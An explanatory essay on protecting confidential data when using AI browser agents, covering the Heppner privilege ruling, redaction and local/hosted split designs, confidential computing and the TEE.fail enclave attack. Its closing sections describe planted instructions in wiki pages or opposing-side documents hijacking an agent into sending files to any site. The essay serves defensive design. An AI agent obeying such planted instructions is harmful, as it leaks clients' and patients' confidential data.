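Sending information to a model provider may forfeit attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between clients and lawyers out of evidence. In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that about 31 documents recording an accused executive's conversations with Claude were not privileged. The executive, Bradley Heppner, had used the chatbot to work out his defence without his lawyers asking him to. Rakoff held that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers told him in confidence, he lost the privilege for it "just as if he had shared it with any other third party".

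Some data can't go to a model provider, however good the provider's terms, because someone has agreed not to share it. For example, a client may tell a lawyer to keep a file off all outside services, or a supplier may share designs under an agreement that names the few people who can see them.

Browser agents complicate the argument for local models because the data they read is on websites. If a law firm keeps its files in a hosted document service, a third party already has them with permission, and a local model only avoids sending them to a second one. Data that must not reach any third party should be kept on a site that its holder runs, such as a hospital's own records server.

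### Receiving data under a contract

The premise about contracts is true of ordinary hosted models, since a provider has to receive a page to process it. It is less clear whether receiving the page counts as disclosure. Rakoff's comparison with "any other third party" suggests that it does. But he also relied on Anthropic's consumer privacy policy, which allowed the company to train on chats and pass them to others, and a business contract may forbid both.

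Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* argues that using an enterprise AI service would not count as disclosure to a third party under the ruling. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) says it is an overstatement to claim that using AI in legal matters automatically waives privilege. These are lawyers' opinions, and another court could disagree.

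A local model would have solved only part of Heppner's problem. Rakoff also noted that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use it. Both points would apply to a local model. Local storage would not have kept the documents from the government either, because FBI agents seized them in a search of his home.

### A careful provider and a careless laptop owner

One objection to keeping data local is that the data may be safer with a well-run provider than on a badly kept laptop. A large provider has security staff, while a laptop owner may skip updates, lose the machine or open Ollama to the whole office network.

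This reply doesn't help when the holder has promised not to disclose the data at all, because a lawyer still needs the client's permission however good the provider's security is. But where the holder may use outside companies on certain conditions, the choice depends on which option is riskier, and a small office without technical staff may well be safer with a provider. A firm can also keep control of the data by running a model on a locked-down server that it maintains properly, rather than on a laptop.

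This argument justifies a local model only for a fairly narrow class of data. For other data, several designs reduce what the provider receives while still using hosted models or rented hardware.

### Redaction before sending

A harness can remove or replace private details before it sends a page. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents that operate phone apps from screenshots. A local model first reads the user's task and lists what the agent needs, such as photos of a cat. At each step, the system identifies the kind of screen, divides it into text, icons and images, and masks private items that the task doesn't need. It replaces names with placeholders, using the same one in the task and on the screen so that the hosted model can match them.

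The researchers tested CAPED on 28 tasks containing planted private details. They scored how much an observer could infer from the uploaded screenshots, excluding details the task required. For successful runs, the weighted score fell from 0.766 with raw screenshots to 0.268 with CAPED. Replacing text alone lowered it only to 0.752, because photos and other visual clues remained. In a broader test, the agent completed 64 of 116 tasks with CAPED and 77 without it.

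CAPED treats unrecognised screens as public, which would be a serious weakness in a browser, where an agent can visit any site. It also lets through any data the task needs. In the laptop job it could hide the user's name and card digits, but if the user wanted a summary of an email, the provider would have to receive the email.

Redaction can hide only what the local software recognises as private. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 4,080 screenshots in which people had marked the private items. On average, the models found 52.9% of the items on Android screens but only 13.5% on PC screens, which hold more text. The test counted an item as found only if the model got both its text and its position roughly right, so a real tool might still cover some of the items counted as missed. Even so, the PC result is a reason not to rely on automatic redaction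 for a medical or legal page.

*MaskClaw* (2026) lets the local software show an item, mask it, or ask the user. Asking could catch some doubtful cases, but the user gets more approval requests.

### A local reader and a hosted planner

Another design keeps the full page on the user's machine and sends the hosted model selected parts. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, built one for phone apps, with the local models running under Ollama on a consumer graphics card:

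1. The software divides the screen into blocks of related items.
2. The local model suggests a next step for each block.
3. The hosted model receives the suggestions, without the blocks, and picks or writes the next step.
4. The local model ranks the blocks by how useful they are for that step and sends the top one.
5. The hosted model chooses an action, or asks for another block if it needs more information.

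The team tested this on two sets of phone tasks, DroidTask and the harder AndroidLab. Each cell gives the DroidTask result, then the AndroidLab result.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Reduction in screen items sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone (hosted) | 74.1% / 44.9% | None |
| GPT-4o with local Gemma 2 9B | 69.2% / 37.8% | 55.6% / 35.0% |
| GPT-4o with local Qwen2.5 7B | 61.5% / 41.8% | 41.9% / 30.0% |
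| Gemma 2 9B alone (local) | 32.9% / 17.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B alone (local) | 14.7% / 5.1% | 100% |

With Gemma, the split design scored 5 to 7 percentage points lower on task success than GPT-4o alone, but far higher than Gemma alone. It took about one and a half times as long. These are 2024 models, so a current small model might narrow the gap.

The number of sensitive items sent fell by 70% on DroidTask but by 39% on AndroidLab. On AndroidLab, the number of payments, passwords and similar items sent fell only from 102 to 90, perhaps because the tasks needed most of them. The counts exclude anything private that the local model writes into its suggestions, although it is instructed not to include details from the screen.

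*MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes a local agent that starts the job and checks every few steps whether it has gone off course. If it has, and its context contains no sensitive data, it hands the job to a hosted agent. Privacy therefore depends on how well the local model judges what is sensitive, and an agent that gets stuck on a private page gets no help from the hosted one.

### A model in the organisation's own cloud account

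An organisation can also rent a machine with graphics cards in its own cloud account and run an open-weight model there. The model's developer receives none of the data, and the organisation controls the logs. The organisation can run models far too large for a desktop, so it isn't limited to the task success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model. However, the cloud operator owns the hardware and, without further protection, could in principle read the machine's memory.

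An organisation that buys access to a closed model through a cloud platform doesn't run the model itself. The platform's terms may also require sharing data with the model's developer, as Google Cloud's do for some Claude models.

A clinic that keeps patient records in its own cloud account still needs a contract with the cloud company. HHS, the US health department, treats a cloud company that stores a clinic's records as a business associate, even if the records are encrypted and the company has no key.

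### Confidential computing

Confidential computing aims to stop a server's operator from reading what runs on it. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's software never receives. Newer NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) extend this protection to the model, prompts and answers while processing them.

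The user needs proof that the enclave is real before sending anything to it. Attestation provides this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the hardware's part, and Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe a chat protocol built on it. Together, the steps are roughly these:

1. The server loads the model's software into the enclave. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
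2. The GPU produces its own signed report that it is genuine and in confidential mode.
3. The user's software and the enclave exchange temporary keys, from which both derive a shared secret.
4. The user's software checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects. If anything fails, it sends no data. The GPU also withholds its session keys until the reports pass.
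5. The user's software encrypts the page with the shared secret, and only the enclave can decrypt it. Each message includes a one-time value so that an attacker can't record it and send it again.

The signed report identifies the software but doesn't prove that the software is harmless. If the approved program writes every prompt to a log outside the enclave, attestation will still succeed, and the operator can read the log. Someone has to inspect the code that matches the fingerprint, which is possible only if the operator publishes the code or lets an auditor read it.

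Confidential inference doesn't change the model, so there is no reason to expect it to complete fewer tasks. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. The loss shrank as inputs and batches grew. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

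Brave has adopted this for Leo, the assistant in its browser, using enclaves run by NEAR AI. Brave announced the change on 20 November 2025, according to Privacy Guides' *Brave Announces Verifiable and Transparent TEE Support in Leo* (2025). Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* explains that the attestation report includes fingerprints of the model and the code, and claims that checking the report gives "absolute assurance" that the enclave is genuine.

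That claim is too strong, because researchers had published a way to fake such reports the month before. The attack, TEE.fail, uses a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. Intel and AMD processors encrypt the same data to the same scrambled text each time, so an attacker who watches the traffic can find patterns and work out secret keys. SecurityWeek reports that these include the keys that sign attestation reports, and that an attacker can use them to defeat NVIDIA's protection and run AI workloads outside any enclave. Software that checked a faked report would then send the user's private pages to an unprotected machine.

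To use TEE.fail, an attacker needs physical access to a server and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system's kernel. Most outsiders have neither, but the server's operator has both. TEE.fail came a few weeks after two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, which worked on an older type of memory (The Hacker News, 2025). Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious employee with remote access or someone with a stolen administrator password, but the user still has to trust the operator to guard the building and not to attack its own machines.

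The table compares what each option hides.

| Option | What the model's operator receives | Who could still read the rest | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Whatever the task needs, plus private items the software missed | Nobody new | 64 tasks completed instead of 77 (CAPED) |
| Local reader, hosted planner | The task, suggested steps and selected parts of the page | Nobody new | 5 to 7 points of task success with Gemma (CORE) |
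| Open-weight model in own cloud account | Nothing reaches the developer | The cloud operator, in principle | Depends on the model chosen |
| Confidential computing | Encrypted pages | An operator that breaks the enclave or runs code that keeps logs | Up to about 8% of throughput |

### Four cases

The decisions below cover where the model runs, the type of account, the browser profile (a separate set of cookies and logins) and the sites the agent may open.

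A price comparison uses public pages, so confidentiality gives no reason to use a local model. A hosted model will probably do the job better and be more resistant to planted reviews. The user should create a profile with no logins, so that the shops' pages don't include a name or card digits, and let the agent visit only the three shops. The agent can return the comparison as its answer, and the user can paste it into the notes app. A consumer account with training turned off is enough.

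**A company's internal wiki** holds mostly information the company owns, so the company can decide who processes it. It can use a hosted model under a business contract that rules out training on its data, with zero data retention if it can get it. Employees shouldn't use personal subscriptions. The agent should have its own read-only wiki login, and the browser should block every other site, including images from outside servers. An employee or contractor could still plant an instruction on a wiki page, but the agent would have nowhere to send what it read. Sections covered by customers' confidentiality agreements may need a model in the company's own cloud account, if the agreements allow even that.

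For a lawyer's client file, a model on the firm's own hardware is the safer default, because the courts have not settled how privilege applies to business AI services. The firm could use a hosted model if its contract with the provider rules out training on the data and the client has agreed. A lawyer is also better placed than Heppner was, because the protection for legal working papers covers material prepared by or for a lawyer.

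A law firm's client file may contain documents from the opposing side, and any of them could include a planted instruction. The firm should use a separate browser profile for each client, with a read-only login to the firm's document system and no access to other sites. It should do legal research in another session that never opens the file, because a search query could reveal facts about the case.

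A small clinic that uses a browser agent to copy patient appointments from a portal into its calendar should use a hosted model through a business account, with a business associate agreement that covers the exact feature the agent uses. The law permits this, and running the model on a reception desk computer would probably be worse. A hospital with its own security staff could reasonably run a model on its own servers instead. Confidential computing would be a useful extra, but HHS's position on encrypted records suggests that the clinic would still need the agreement. The agent's login should give access to appointments but not full medical histories, and the browser should allow only the portal and the calendar. Staff should approve each new calendar entry.

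| Case | Model | Account | Browser profile | Permitted sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison | Hosted | Consumer, with training off | No logins | The three shops |
| Internal wiki | Hosted | Business, with no training | Read-only wiki login | The wiki |
| Client file | Firm's own hardware | None, with cloud features off | One per client, read-only | The firm's document system |
| Patient records (small clinic) | Hosted | Business, with a business associate agreement | Login limited to appointments | The portal and the clinic's calendar |

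### Where the model runs and where the agent can go

In all four cases, the choice of model determines who receives pages in ordinary use, but it is no substitute for limits on what an attacker can do with the agent, or vice versa.

| | Unrestricted browsing | Restricted browsing |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model** | The provider receives every page the agent opens. A hijacked agent can use any logged-in account and send data to any site. | The provider receives pages only from permitted sites. A hijacked agent can misuse only those sites. |
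| **Local model** | No model provider receives the pages. A hijacked agent can still use any logged-in account and send data to any site. | No model provider receives the pages. A hijacked agent can misuse only the permitted sites. |

The choices do affect each other. Restricting which sites the agent can visit also reduces what a hosted provider receives, and a small local model needs the restrictions more because it is more likely to follow planted instructions. If the lawyer moved from a restricted hosted agent to an unrestricted local one, the model provider would no longer receive the file, but a planted instruction in the opposing side's documents could now make the agent send it to anyone.
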